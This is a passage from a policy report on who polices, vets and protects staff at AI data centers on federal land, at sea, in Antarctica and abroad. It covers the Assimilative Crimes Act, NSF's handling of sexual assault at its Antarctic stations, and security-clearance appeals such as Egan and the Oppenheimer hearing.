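Residents of an AI campus in an enclave could therefore expect to vote in state elections. But the ruling depends on how fully a state treats people living in an enclave as state residents, and Marshall noted that Congress could still reduce the states' powers over enclaves. Residents who voted for a governor and a school board would still have no direct say over the officials who ran the gate and assigned housing.

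### Borrowing state criminal law

Congress has made serious crimes such as murder, assault, arson and theft federal offenses in enclaves. The Justice Department's *The General Crimes Act* lists the main ones. But federal law has no general drunk driving offense, for example, so a drunk driver could escape punishment if nothing filled the gap.

The Assimilative Crimes Act fills gaps in federal criminal law by borrowing from the surrounding state's law. If no act of Congress already punishes the conduct, a federal prosecutor can charge the person in federal court with the state crime, as the state defined it on the day of the conduct. The U.S. Code requires "a like punishment", so a federal judge sentences within the state's range. The Justice Department's *Assimilative Crimes Act, 18 U.S.C. § 13*, adds that these prosecutions enforce federal law, even though the state wrote the details, and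 that they cannot override other federal policies.

Prosecutors use the act often. *Laws of States adopted for areas within Federal jurisdiction*, a page from TRAC, a research group that tracks federal enforcement, counts 554 convictions in fiscal year 2026, apparently up to March. The act applies only where federal jurisdiction is exclusive or shared. It does not adopt state civil law, so it could not have helped Sibyl Chaney.

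### Barring people from a base

A military commander can order a civilian off a base and forbid them to return. The U.S. Code section *Entering military, naval, or Coast Guard property* makes it a crime to enter a base for a purpose that a law or lawful regulation prohibits. It also makes it a crime for someone to return after the person in charge has removed them or ordered them to stay away. Either offense carries up to six months in prison, a fine or both.

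Returning is much easier to prove because a barred person's mere presence is enough, without proof of a separate criminal intent, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1634*. The manual also limits the law to land in the government's exclusive possession, but the Supreme Court rejected that limit in *United States v. Apel* (2014). The defendant had protested beside a public highway that crossed Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The Court held that the law covers any part of a base under a military commander, including parts the public has a right to pass through.

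TRAC's *Entering military, naval, or Coast Guard property* shows only 11 convictions so far in fiscal year 2026. That count does not measure how well the power works, because most people who receive an order probably obey it and never go to court.

An exclusion order matters more to someone who works on the base than to a protester. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled on the case of Rachel Brawner, a cook for the private company that ran a cafeteria at a naval weapons plant in Washington. Security officers had withdrawn her badge without telling her what they suspected. The Court held, five to four, that she had no right to a hearing, partly because she remained free to work elsewhere. A commander might be able to exclude an AI company's technician in the same way, even if the company still trusted them. The technician would have a harder time finding other work if the only machines they knew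 how to run were inside the base.

### Trespass and guards at nuclear sites

The Energy Department inherited its trespass powers from the Atomic Energy Commission. Its rules on unauthorized entry can cover property under its jurisdiction, administration or custody, but it must post them conspicuously at the site. Someone who willfully breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1,000. If a fence, wall or other barrier encloses the property, the maximum is a $5,000 fine, a year in prison or both. The law appears in the U.S. Code beside *Photographing, etc., of Commission installations; penalty*.

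Anyone who photographs or sketches certain installations on the department's property without permission can also go to prison for up to a year. The same section of the U.S. Code covers pictures taken with aircraft and other flying devices, which would seem to include drones. The section applies only to installations and equipment that the President has designated as needing this protection.

The department's guards can make arrests without a warrant, but only for certain crimes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* covers armed guards who protect nuclear weapons and material, classified matter, nuclear facilities and related property. They may arrest someone for a listed felony if it happens in front of them or they have reasonable grounds to believe the person committed it. They may arrest someone for a listed misdemeanor,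 such as trespass or illegal photography, only if it happens in their presence, according to FindLaw. A guard who learns from a recording that someone trespassed the day before therefore cannot use this power.

The guards' power to make arrests for ordinary crimes such as theft also depends on whether the case involves US property in the custody of the department or its contractors. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2015), the department added assaulting or resisting a federal officer to the list of crimes for which guards can make arrests, but only for guards who are federal employees. It said that federal agents needed this power to protect shipments of nuclear weapons and materials. Contract guards can still make arrests for the other listed crimes.

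The Atomic Energy Act gives these guards no power to arrest people for state crimes. If two electricians fought in the parking lot, a guard could separate them but might have to call an officer with wider authority to make an arrest. Guards at the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil store, work under separate rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* (1991). An AI site would not get guards with arrest powers just because the Energy Department owned the land.

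### AI data centers on leased federal land

The Biden and Trump administrations have both tried to put private data centers on federal land. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to find sites for AI data centers. His order would have made developers follow standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including the security of model weights. President Trump revoked that order in July and issued his own, which told departments to make land available and speed up permits. The departments can still put security conditions in a lease.

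The Energy Department chose four sites in July 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In October the Air Force invited companies to propose data centers on about 3,100 acres across five bases:

- Arnold in Tennessee
- Davis-Monthan in Arizona
- Edwards in California
- McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey
- Robins in Georgia

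These offers of land did not settle who would police the sites. Leasing land to a company does not normally change the jurisdiction, whether the site is a federal enclave or under state law. In New Mexico, for example, the 1912 statute gives the United States exclusive jurisdiction for as long as it owns the land, so an enclave there would remain one even with a private data center on it.

The table applies the enforcement tools to a privately owned AI data center on such land.

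| Tool | Would it cover the data center? |
|---|---|
| State criminal law | Yes, unless the parcel is an exclusive enclave |
| Assimilative Crimes Act | Only under exclusive or shared jurisdiction |
| Commander's power to bar people | Probably, if the parcel stays part of a base under military command. Not on Energy Department land |
| Nuclear-site trespass law | Possibly, if the Energy Department keeps custody or administration of the parcel and posts its rules |
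| Nuclear-site photography ban | Only on Energy Department property, and only if the President designates the site or its equipment |
| Energy Department guards' arrest powers | Perhaps for trespass, but generally not for theft of the company's own property |

The last row matters most for an AI company because its chips and model weights belong to the company, not to the United States. A guard at a nuclear laboratory could have clear authority to arrest someone for stealing a government computer, but no authority under the same rule to arrest someone for stealing a drive full of weights from the data center next door. Classified work at the site could change this, because the guards are already responsible for protecting classified matter.

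The main legal advantage of a military base is that the commander can bar a suspicious person before they steal anything, and returning is then a federal crime. A company on private land can give the same order, but must rely on local police and prosecutors to enforce it. Federal land adds little to the law against theft, since the trade secret law that prosecutors used against Linwei Ding applies on private land too.

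Enclave status could also exempt a facility from some state laws that limit vetting and monitoring. Suppose part of a base in California became an enclave in 1950. A court might well refuse to apply the state's 1975 law on investigative background reports or its 2018 consumer privacy law to people who work there, because both laws came after 1950. California's basic ban on non-compete agreements dates from 1872 and would probably still apply, though the stronger provisions of 2024 might not.

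This would be a poor reason to choose a site. Many researchers would still work in city offices, and a company usually vets applicants before they reach the data center, so the state could argue that its law applied to the background check. Staff in the enclave would lose protections that their colleagues kept, regardless of how sensitive their jobs were. If Congress wants different vetting rules for weight custodians, a narrow federal law of the kind proposed in Just Security would cover them wherever they work.

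The state would also have reason to complain. As Marshall noted, Congress lets states tax a company's interest in land it leases on a base. A state could therefore collect taxes from a data center that its police could not enter.

A lease can resolve some of these problems by specifying who controls the gate, which guards may carry weapons and whether the commander must notify the company before barring one of its staff. It cannot give private guards federal arrest powers or create shared jurisdiction by itself. On military land, however, the secretary of the service concerned can return some or all jurisdiction to a state that agrees to accept it, without the new act of Congress that Los Alamos had to wait for. The best time to do this would be before anyone moves in, because an employee who is assaulted or unpaid should not first have to find a 1943 letter to establish who has jurisdiction.

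## Enforcement at sea, in Antarctica and abroad

The legal boundary at Los Alamos ran through the town, but residents could still drive to a federal court. People on a ship or at an Antarctic station may be weeks from the nearest court, and staff at a campus abroad are subject to another country's police and judges. Someone is legally in charge in each of these places, but that person may have few powers or be far away.

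### Who is in charge

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship on the high seas is under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, the country whose flag it flies. The flag state must control the ship, its master and its crew. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts most of these rules as customary law. Shipowners can usually choose a flag, and many choose Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands, so the police with the clearest authority over a crime on board may be in a distant country.

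The master commands the ship and keeps order until it reaches port. The master can restrain someone who endangers the ship or the people on it, but cannot try or sentence them.

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty sets aside seven countries' territorial claims without deciding whether they are valid. It makes official observers, exchange scientists and their staff answerable only to their own countries. It has no such rule for the cooks, electricians and mechanics who keep a station running, so their home countries have to cover them under national law.

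The United States does this through its special maritime and territorial jurisdiction, a list of places where federal law punishes ordinary crimes such as assault. The list includes federal enclaves, as well as any place outside the jurisdiction of every nation if a US national commits the offense or is its victim. The jurisdiction covers American contractors, researchers and civilian officials in Antarctica, according to *Law Enforcement Perspectives on Sexual Assault and Stalking Issues* (2023), from the Office of Inspector General at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that runs the US stations there.

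At a site in a foreign country, the host state has authority over everyone, including the company's American staff. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 (MEJA) lets US prosecutors charge people who work for or accompany the US armed forces abroad, if their conduct would be punishable by more than a year in prison had it occurred within the special jurisdiction. In 2004 Congress added contractors of other federal agencies, but only to the extent that their work supports the Defense Department's mission.

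That condition has caused long disputes. In September 2007 guards from Blackwater, a security company under contract to the State Department, killed at least 14 civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. The guards argued that MEJA did not cover them because they had been protecting diplomats. An appeals court rejected the argument in 2017. Congress has considered bills to cover all federal contractors abroad but has not passed one.

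The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA) does not cover an AI company that works only for commercial customers. When a US national is the offender or victim, the special maritime and territorial jurisdiction of the United States covers US bases, embassies and other government premises abroad, but not private data centers.

### One assault and one theft

Suppose an American technician at an AI site breaks an American colleague's jaw and a week later copies a secret training recipe onto a drive. The table covers the assault in four settings.

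| Setting | Who investigates | Who can detain him | Who can remove him | Who can prosecute | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberian-flagged ship on the high seas | Liberia, with evidence the master has kept | The master, until port | The master, at a port that will admit him | Liberia, and the United States on some voyages | Days or weeks to reach port |
| US station in Antarctica | The station manager, then federal agents | The station manager, in an emergency | NSF | The United States | Days in summer, perhaps months in winter |
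| Private campus in Abu Dhabi | Local police | Local police | The company, if the authorities let him leave | The United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Police the same day |
| US military base abroad | Military or local police, depending on the base agreement | The same | The commander | The United States, the host state or both | Police the same day |

The United States has jurisdiction over the assault on a foreign ship only if the ship is on a voyage with a scheduled departure from or arrival in the United States. A floating data center that stayed in one place for years would not be on such a voyage.

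The largest enforcement gap is at the private campus. If UAE prosecutors dropped an assault case there, US prosecutors usually could not take it over, because no general federal law punishes one American for assaulting another on private property abroad.

US prosecutors could charge the theft in all four settings. Federal trade secret law covers conduct abroad if the thief is a US citizen or permanent resident, or if any act that furthered the theft took place in the United States. At the Abu Dhabi campus, US law would therefore cover the theft of the company's recipe but not the assault on the employee. The trade secret law might not cover a foreign colleague who stole the recipe without using a computer or accomplice in the United States.

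US prosecutors can charge a thief who is abroad but may not be able to bring him to court. The United States has had no extradition treaty with the UAE, for example, and getting records or witnesses from a foreign government can take months. On a ship, the master can search for a stolen drive and lock it away, but may not know how to preserve it as evidence.

Isolation generally hinders the response to an assault more than the response to a theft. A company can copy its access logs to another country in seconds, and a thief at a polar station in winter cannot take a stolen drive anywhere, though he might send a short recipe by satellite. After an assault, injuries heal, and a trained person generally has only a few days to collect physical evidence if the assault was sexual. The victim may also have to eat in the same room as the attacker until transport arrives.

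### The station manager as a police officer

NSF runs three year-round stations in Antarctica: McMurdo, Amundsen-Scott at the South Pole, and Palmer. The manager of McMurdo, which has the most people, is responsible for law enforcement at all the US research sites, along with many other duties. A 1992 authorization from the Justice Department allows the manager to serve as a special deputy US marshal.

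The manager can make an arrest only if the situation is too urgent to wait, the offense is one of 24 listed, and the suspect and the victim are both "United States persons". The list includes sexual abuse but, as of 2023, not stalking. The manager must call the US Attorney's Office in Hawaii immediately after learning of an alleged crime. The required training is a basic course for federal investigators, with no specialized instruction on sexual assault.

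Holding a suspect is also difficult. In 1996, after an American assaulted two others at McMurdo, staff kept him under observation until the FBI arrived. Nearly 20 years later, the deputy marshal was still worried about having no holding cell for dangerous people. NSF sometimes sends the suspect home while the investigation continues, which protects the victim and can also change where a trial takes place. Federal law generally allows a trial in the district where the suspect first arrives or is arrested, and otherwise in his home district.

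For years, reviewers saw little need for more law enforcement. A 2005 audit called crime rare and the arrangements effective. A team led by the US Attorney for Hawaii visited in 2018 and reported that law enforcement needed only a small fraction of staff time. The team credited a caring community, medical and psychological screening, and contracts that made dismissal easy. These reviews relied on the low number of known crimes, but that number would also be low if victims didn't report them.

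### The 2022 assessment

NSF commissioned an assessment of sexual harassment and assault, which was finished in June 2022 and released that August. The contractor combined a survey with interviews and focus groups, mainly of people who had gone to Antarctica between the summers of 2018 and 2021. In the survey, 47 percent of women and 33 percent of men considered sexual assault a problem in the community. The Associated Press reported that 59 percent of women in the assessment said they had experienced harassment or assault in Antarctica.

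The interviews show how much people depended on their employers. One participant described a woman at McMurdo who carried a hammer and kept changing rooms out of fear. The personnel office had told her to carry a radio while it investigated. A survivor of an assault said she quit without reporting it because she expected to lose her job. Another account described a supervisor who tried to get into women's bedrooms with his master keys. Since late 2022, US law has required many American ships to log each use of a master key, and any staff lodge could do the same at low cost.

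The assessment did not measure how often assaults happened, and NSF had not asked the contractor to verify individual accounts, so its findings are better evidence of distrust than of the crime rate. They still undermine the earlier reviewers' confidence, because a station with many unreported assaults would have looked just as safe to them.

Employers' figures can have the same weakness. Leidos, the main support contractor, told Congress that it had received no allegations of sexual assault from May 2017 to April 2022. In a reply reproduced in Vote Smart's *Lucas and Lofgren Demand Clarity on Reports of Sexual Assault*, two members of Congress called this untrue because Leidos had received one in January 2020. A company representative had said that the alleged assault took place before Leidos's contract began. CBS News reports that women at McMurdo told the Associated Press their employers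 had minimized their complaints, often leaving them or others in more danger.

NSF later ran a larger survey of people who had deployed between 2022 and 2024. It invited 2,760 people and received 679 complete responses. NSF's *Fact Sheet on USAP SAHCS Data* (2025) gives the main results:

- Of the 521 people who answered the questions on their own experiences, 40.7 percent reported at least one incident of harassment or assault.
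- The most common incidents were offensive remarks, unwanted attention and unwanted touching.
- Supervisors were responsible for 17.6 percent of incidents.
- Only 20.2 percent of victims made an official report.

People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. The 40.7 percent is about 212 people. If none of the other recipients had experienced an incident, the true share would be 212 out of 2,760, or just under 8 percent. It could be anywhere above that, so the survey cannot show whether Antarctica is worse than other workplaces.

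Victims' reasons for not reporting are more useful to other employers. Among those who did not report, 46.7 percent did not trust that anyone would punish the offender, 35 percent feared that colleagues would shun them, and a quarter feared retaliation from their employer. A researcher who surveyed women in the Australian Antarctic program in 2018 wrote on gCaptain that women rarely report harassment when the personnel office is more than 4,000 kilometers away, and often fear that a complaint will end their Antarctic careers.

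An isolated AI site would face the same obstacle in its insider-threat program, which relies partly on staff to report each other. People who would not report an assault on themselves may be even less willing to report that a colleague has taken home a storage drive.

### What changed, and what happened to the cases

NSF began taking over some of the work it had left to its contractor. In September 2022 it changed the support contract so that employees removed for sexual assault or harassment could not return for three years. It sent a victim advocate to Antarctica each summer and opened a helpline in April 2023. In *OIG's Investigative Response to Sexual Assault in Antarctica*, Inspector General Allison Lerner (2023) presented a plan for her office to investigate crimes with the FBI, federal prosecutors and the deputy marshal.

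Her agents began responding remotely in July 2023. During the 2024–25 summer season, the office sent two teams of two investigators to Antarctica for 30 days each, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General (2025). For the following season, it planned to keep agents there from mid-October to late February. That schedule would leave more than seven months without an agent on site, including the winter, when the victim advocate also works remotely.

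Employers' investigations remained uneven. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's U.S. Antarctic Program Sexual Harassment Prevention and Response* (2024) found that the support contract set no standards for them. Each company used its own personnel department, and people who complained often did not learn the result or whether the offender could return. Reviewers thought this might have contributed to the lack of trust.

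The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges for the U.S. National Science Foundation in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) adds that some staff feared retaliation for raising ordinary safety concerns. It also cites a 2022 finding that NSF had relied on the contractor's less rigorous vetting instead of applying its own rules, a problem NSF has since corrected. NSF was seeking a contractor for a 20-year contract worth up to $8 billion, so it could write investigation standards and minimum staffing into the terms.

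The office has published the outcomes of several recent cases.

| Allegation or offense | Station | Criminal case | Other sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher inappropriately touched a graduate student | Palmer | Prosecutors declined | Three-year ban |
| Contract employee stalked and harassed a coworker | McMurdo | Prosecutors declined, and the victim did not want charges | Undecided by March 2026 |
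| Contract employee sexually assaulted a coworker | McMurdo | Prosecutors declined | Undecided by March 2026 |
| Subcontractor's employee solicited a minor | South Pole | Indictment in Florida, no verdict reported | None reported |
| Firefighter forged medical screening documents | McMurdo | One year of probation | Three-year ban from federal awards |

The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Case Closeout Memorandum* (2025) covers the Palmer case. Its *Semiannual Report to Congress* for October 2025 to March 2026 covers the McMurdo assault and stalking cases, and its earlier *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) covers the firefighter's ban.

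The South Pole case shows how slowly the process can move. Prosecutors announced the indictment about a year after the alleged crime of February and March 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Middle District of Florida's *St. Cloud Man Indicted for Trafficking a Minor* (2026). They charged the man in the district where he lived, not in Hawaii.

Prosecutors gave no public reasons for declining the other three cases. All three were complaints between colleagues, while the two that reached court involved forged papers or activity on the station's network. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but data theft at a remote site may well be easier to prosecute than assault, because computers keep records.

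### Tools that need no court

When prosecutors decline a case or cannot act in time, the employer has to rely on its own powers, each of which is limited by law. NSF banned the researcher at Palmer after finding it more likely than not that the misconduct had occurred, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

| Tool | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of access | The employer or site operator | Must leave the person with food, heat, medical care and a way to call for help |
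| Confinement to quarters | A ship's master, or an officer with arrest powers | Generally lasts only as long as the danger or disobedience. A private employer on land risks a claim for false imprisonment |
| Removal | The operator, the master or the host state | Needs transport and a country that will admit the person |
| Dismissal | The employer | Employment law and the contract still apply, and the operator must keep the person safe until they can leave |
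| Forfeited pay | The employer, under a law or contract | An American seaman loses at most four days' wages for one act of willful disobedience. On land, wages already earned usually have strong protection |
| Arbitration | The company and the employee, by agreement | Can award money but cannot punish a crime. Since 2022, US law has let people who allege sexual harassment or assault choose court instead |

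US shipping law also protects the accused seaman. The master must record the offense in the ship's log, read the entry to the seaman and record any reply. A station or data center could adopt the same practice without a new law, and the written record would help whoever reviews the case months later.

Cutting off computer access is the best immediate response to suspected theft at an AI site because the company can do it from another continent. It doesn't protect an assault victim, who needs to be kept away from the attacker. Locking the attacker in his room would separate them, but someone has to bring him meals and watch the door, and at a small station that person is probably a friend of the attacker or the victim.

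A long ban matters most to people who hope to return. It may deter a seasonal worker who wants an Antarctic career, but not a thief who already has the recipe and a job offer from a rival.

### The 2025 case at SANAE IV

South Africa's SANAE IV base in Antarctica is more than 4,000 kilometers from the country. In 2025 nine people, including scientists, engineers and a doctor, were to live there for about 13 months. A 1962 law applies South African law to the country's citizens in Antarctica, but the nearest South African police officer was across the ocean.

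The team left on February 1. According to the Sunday Independent's *SA not removing Antarctic base member accused of assault* (2025), the environment department received a report on February 27 that one team member had assaulted another. But Modise (2025), in *SA-Antarctica saga*, placed the alleged assault in mid-March. A South African newspaper then published an email in which a team member said they feared the accused and asked for help.

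The department responded remotely, with trained professionals speaking to the people involved almost daily to mediate and repair relationships. Officials also began a labor relations process over the alleged assault and an investigation of alleged sexual harassment, according to SAnews' *Zero-tolerance for misconduct on SA Antarctica base*. Officials denied reports of a sexual assault. The accused man wrote a formal apology to the alleged victim.

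The department did not evacuate anyone. According to KION, which carried CNN's report, the department said that no incident had required a team member's return, and that if one had, it would have replaced the person "with immediate effect". That is hard to reconcile with how remote the base is. ABC News' *Fear at isolated Antarctica base as man accused of attacking colleague, threats* reports that the ship takes about ten days from Cape Town and that its next planned visit was in December, more than nine months after the February report.

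No final outcome seems to have become public, so outsiders cannot judge whether mediation kept the team safe. The case does show that when transport is difficult, an employer has a strong reason to conclude that a problem is manageable, which can distort its judgment of the danger. In a city, an employer can send the accused home for a week while it investigates. At SANAE IV, the department had to choose between keeping the accused and the alleged victim together and paying for an expensive voyage that would leave the base without one of its nine workers.

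It would help to settle in advance who can order an evacuation, what evidence they need and who pays for it. That person should not also be responsible for keeping the base running. A victim should be able to leave first without losing pay, since the employer can move the victim without deciding whether the accused is guilty.

### When transport fails

An employer may be unable to move people even when it wants to. A team of 20 on South Africa's Marion Island, in the southern Indian Ocean, expected a supply ship in April 2026. A shortage of the ingredients for polar diesel, the fuel that keeps the generator running in extreme cold, delayed the ship by six weeks. In mid-May the environment minister ordered an emergency evacuation, and the team reached Cape Town on May 27, according to TimesLIVE's *Marion Island scientists safely in SA after halt to supplies* (2026).

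The department said the team had never been at risk. The team had reserve food, petrol generators and nine stocked huts, although without fuel-saving measures the polar diesel would have lasted only until about May 20. The department has since secured an 18-month supply. Marion Island is South African territory, so South African law clearly applied. The staff were stuck because a fuel shortage elsewhere had delayed the only ship.

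Winter flights from McMurdo are possible but dangerous. ABC News' *American evacuated from US Antarctic base for emergency medical treatment* (2026) reports that a crew evacuated one person for emergency treatment on July 31, 2026. An operator would be less likely to risk an aircrew to separate two people after a fight.

A remote AI site would probably be on a road or near an airport, so its staff could leave more easily than a polar team. But a company that controls the only bus, the gate and the staff housing can make staff depend on it in some of the same ways. Staff should be able to reach outside police, a doctor and transport without asking a manager.

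### AI campuses abroad

The best-known American AI project abroad is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. In May 2025 a group of companies announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on the campus. The Emirati company G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to come online in 2026. Most of the campus's five gigawatts was still a proposal then.

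The US Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the campus's data centers and that the UAE would align its national security rules with those of the United States. The announcements covered partners, power and chips, but not which nationalities could enter the data halls, who would employ the guards or who would handle a crime by an American employee.

Microsoft runs data centers in the UAE. It said in 2025 that it had met strict security conditions to get US export licenses for advanced chips there, but described those conditions only in general terms. Through licenses like these, the Commerce Department can threaten to cut off a company's supply of chips if security fails, but it cannot send US police to arrest an intruder.

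Without a special agreement, the ordinary law of the UAE applies to staff at both kinds of site. The country's financial free zones have their own commercial laws and courts, but federal criminal law still applies inside them. If the technician broke his colleague's jaw at such a site, the company could suspend him and call the local police. It might then be unable to send him home, because the authorities can stop a suspect from leaving during an investigation. The company could not hold his passport to keep him in the country, because UAE labor law forbids employers to keep workers' documents.

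The company's own investigators would need local legal advice. Secretly recording a conversation can be a crime in the UAE, so an American manager who secretly recorded an interview with the technician might also become a suspect.

Deciding whether to report the theft would be harder. Police might recover the drive at the airport, which the company could not do itself, but they would need to know what was on it and might want to examine the company's computers. If the company feared that the host government might steal from it, reporting the crime could expose more than the technician had taken. Before the first model arrives, the company should therefore agree with both governments on who may examine seized devices and whether a US expert must be present.

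### Floating data centers

Most existing floating data centers are close to shore. Nautilus Data Technologies opened one on a barge at the Port of Stockton, California, in 2021. Larger ones are still proposals. In October 2025, OpenAI and Samsung companies agreed to explore developing them together. The Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and a partner have planned to convert a ship into a data center by 2027.

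No crewed AI data center seems to have operated on the high seas. The law governing staff on a floating data center would depend on where it was.

| Location | Main authority over staff |
|---|---|
| Moored in a port | The coastal state |
| Moored within 12 nautical miles of the coast | The coastal state |
| Fixed installation within 200 nautical miles | The coastal state |
| Ship on the high seas | The flag state |

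The convention limits arrests on foreign ships passing through coastal waters, but those limits do not cover a data center moored there for years. The law is less clear for a ship anchored between 12 and 200 nautical miles from shore. Its owner could argue that the flag state has authority over the crew, while the coastal state could argue that the ship is an installation and therefore under its own authority.

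Local police could easily board a barge at a California pier, and the state's limits on monitoring and non-compete agreements would generally apply. Moving the barge to the high seas might remove those limits, but the company would also lose access to local police, nearby hospitals and probably the power grid. It would depend on the barge's flag state for law enforcement, and that state might have no naval vessel within a thousand miles.

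Anyone who tried to steal the weights by force would have a similar advantage. The company could carry armed guards if the flag state allowed it, but the guards would have no general police powers, and their weapons could cause legal trouble in the next port. Accused staff would have no local court to appeal to. A ship's master who worked for the AI company might confine them to protect the company's secrets as well as the ship.

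### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center in one country that holds another country's information under special legal protection. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first such agreement in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of important government records in Luxembourg so that its government can keep working after a cyberattack or invasion. Luxembourg officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent, and the data is immune from search and seizure.

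Saudi Arabia proposed a broader version in April 2025, when it published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. If enacted, the law would allow foreign governments and companies to keep data in the kingdom under foreign law. The details would depend on the type of hub and, in some cases, on an agreement between governments.

A data embassy's legal protection may not extend to the people who look after the data. Even an ordinary embassy is on the host country's territory, and immunity there depends on a person's status rather than location. An accredited diplomat has broad immunity from prosecution, while a local electrician who assaults someone in the same building generally has none. If a technician at a data embassy worked for a private company, host police might need permission to enter the server room but could arrest him at the gate.

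A rule against entry could make staff less safe if police had to wait for a foreign official's consent before helping an assault victim inside. An agreement could let police enter immediately to protect life while still forbidding them to touch the machines. It would also need to specify who investigates a theft, who may search a departing employee and whether a suspect can leave the country.

Governments have settled these questions in military agreements. Under NATO's 1951 Status of Forces Agreement, the host state and the visiting force's home state share criminal jurisdiction. The home state generally has first claim to try its personnel for crimes against each other or in the course of duty, and the host state has first claim in most other cases. The agreement covers troops, their civilian officials and their families, but generally not the employees of private contractors. An AI company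 could not assume that a similar agreement covered its staff unless the two governments explicitly included them.

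## How staff can contest decisions and report wrongdoing

An AI company can cancel an employee's access in seconds, from any country. If it acts on a mistaken suspicion, the employee needs a way to get that access back. Staff also need a safe way to report danger or abuse, because the managers who control access may be at fault.

### Contesting a government clearance decision

A 1995 executive order sets out the basic rights of anyone who is denied a federal clearance or loses one. The agency must give written reasons, as far as national security allows, and provide the supporting documents on request. The person can reply with a lawyer's help and appear before an official who did not investigate the case. They can then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

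The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2016) sets out the Energy Department's more detailed process, which also covers contractors' staff. When security officials receive damaging information about an employee, they normally try to resolve it first, for example by talking to the employee, but they can skip this step if they see an immediate threat. If they recommend suspending the employee's access, the local manager has two working days to suspend it, continue it or take some other action.

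If doubts remain, the employee can let the manager decide on the existing file or ask for a hearing. An administrative judge, who is a department lawyer, runs the hearing and can order witnesses to attend. Employees may bring a lawyer at their own expense, present evidence and question most witnesses. The judge can sometimes consider a statement from a confidential informant whom the employee cannot question, but must take that disadvantage into account.

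Officials must resolve any doubt in favor of national security, so employees lose close cases. The judge must also ignore how much losing the employee would harm the department's work. An AI company would find this second rule hard to adopt, because it would have to hold its best researcher to the same standard as everyone else.

| Step after the manager suspends access | Time allowed |
|---|---|
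| Manager proposes a formal review | 10 days |
| Head of personnel security decides whether to proceed | 30 days |
| Manager delivers a letter with detailed reasons | 30 days |
| Employee asks for a hearing | 20 days |
| Hearing begins | 60 days |
| Judge decides, after receiving the transcript | 30 days |
| Department passes the decision to the employee | 25 days |
| Total | 205 days |

On this timetable, the hearing could start five months after the suspension. The employee could wait nearly seven months for the result, not counting the time taken by the hearing and the preparation of the transcript. According to the eCFR, an employee who asks for a hearing too late can lose the right to one, but the department's delays give the employee no rights.

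Either side can appeal to a panel at headquarters. The Department of Energy (2016) decided that employees could not give the panel new evidence of rehabilitation, because a judge at a hearing is better placed to weigh it. An employee who stopped drinking shortly before the hearing ended, for example, could not cite another six months of sobriety on appeal.

### Why courts rarely overturn these decisions

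Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a Navy base in Washington state that repaired nuclear missile submarines. In 1983 the Navy denied him a clearance, citing convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two earlier convictions he had left off his application, and past drinking problems. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society, had misunderstood the form and had not had a problem with alcohol for three years. Every job at the base was sensitive, so he lost his job. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees.

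In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to three, that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not decide whether the Navy had been right to deny an employee a security clearance. The Board could check only that the job required a clearance, that the Navy had denied it, and that the Navy had followed the proper procedure. Justice Blackmun wrote that no one has a "right" to a clearance. He described the decision to grant or deny one as an attempt to predict someone's behavior, which an outside body without the necessary expertise could not reasonably review.

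Courts have since applied *Egan* well beyond that board. Federal News Network describes a budget analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who sued for discrimination, saying he had lost his clearance because his Muslim wife worked for an Islamic organization. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case in 2013. Employees can still challenge the procedure, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988, after *Egan*, that a dismissed CIA employee could bring constitutional claims.

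Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, argued that officials read too much into the ruling. The case was originally about what Congress meant in one law, and Blackmun acknowledged that Congress could legislate otherwise.

That exception matters for the government-run vetting in the SL5 Task Force's June 2026 revision. If federal adjudicators decided who could enter a Weight Enclave, *Egan* might make it hard for a rejected employee to get a court to examine the reasons. It is unclear whether courts would apply the ruling to unclassified models that a private company owns. If Congress had to authorize this vetting by law, it could specify in the same law who reviews the decisions.

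### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, later advised the Atomic Energy Commission and opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the Commission suspended his clearance. Its charges included his opposition to the bomb and his past ties to Communists, most of which officials had known about for years. After a hearing that lasted almost four weeks in April and May 1954, a three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance.

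The commissioners agreed on June 29, by four votes to one. Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire the next day, so the Commission could have protected the same secrets by letting the contract lapse. Lewis Strauss, the chairman and a long-standing opponent of Oppenheimer, had helped choose the board and the lawyer who presented the case.

Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death. She found that the Commission had broken its own rules, but did not decide whether he should have kept his clearance. The table compares the main faults with the Energy Department's current procedure.

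| Fault in 1954 | Current safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The board spent a week reading FBI files with the Commission's lawyer before the hearing | The judge may not discuss the case privately with either side | The judge and the opposing lawyer work for the same department |
| Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see some of the evidence | The employee gets a summary, as far as national security allows | A lawyer without a clearance still cannot see classified evidence |
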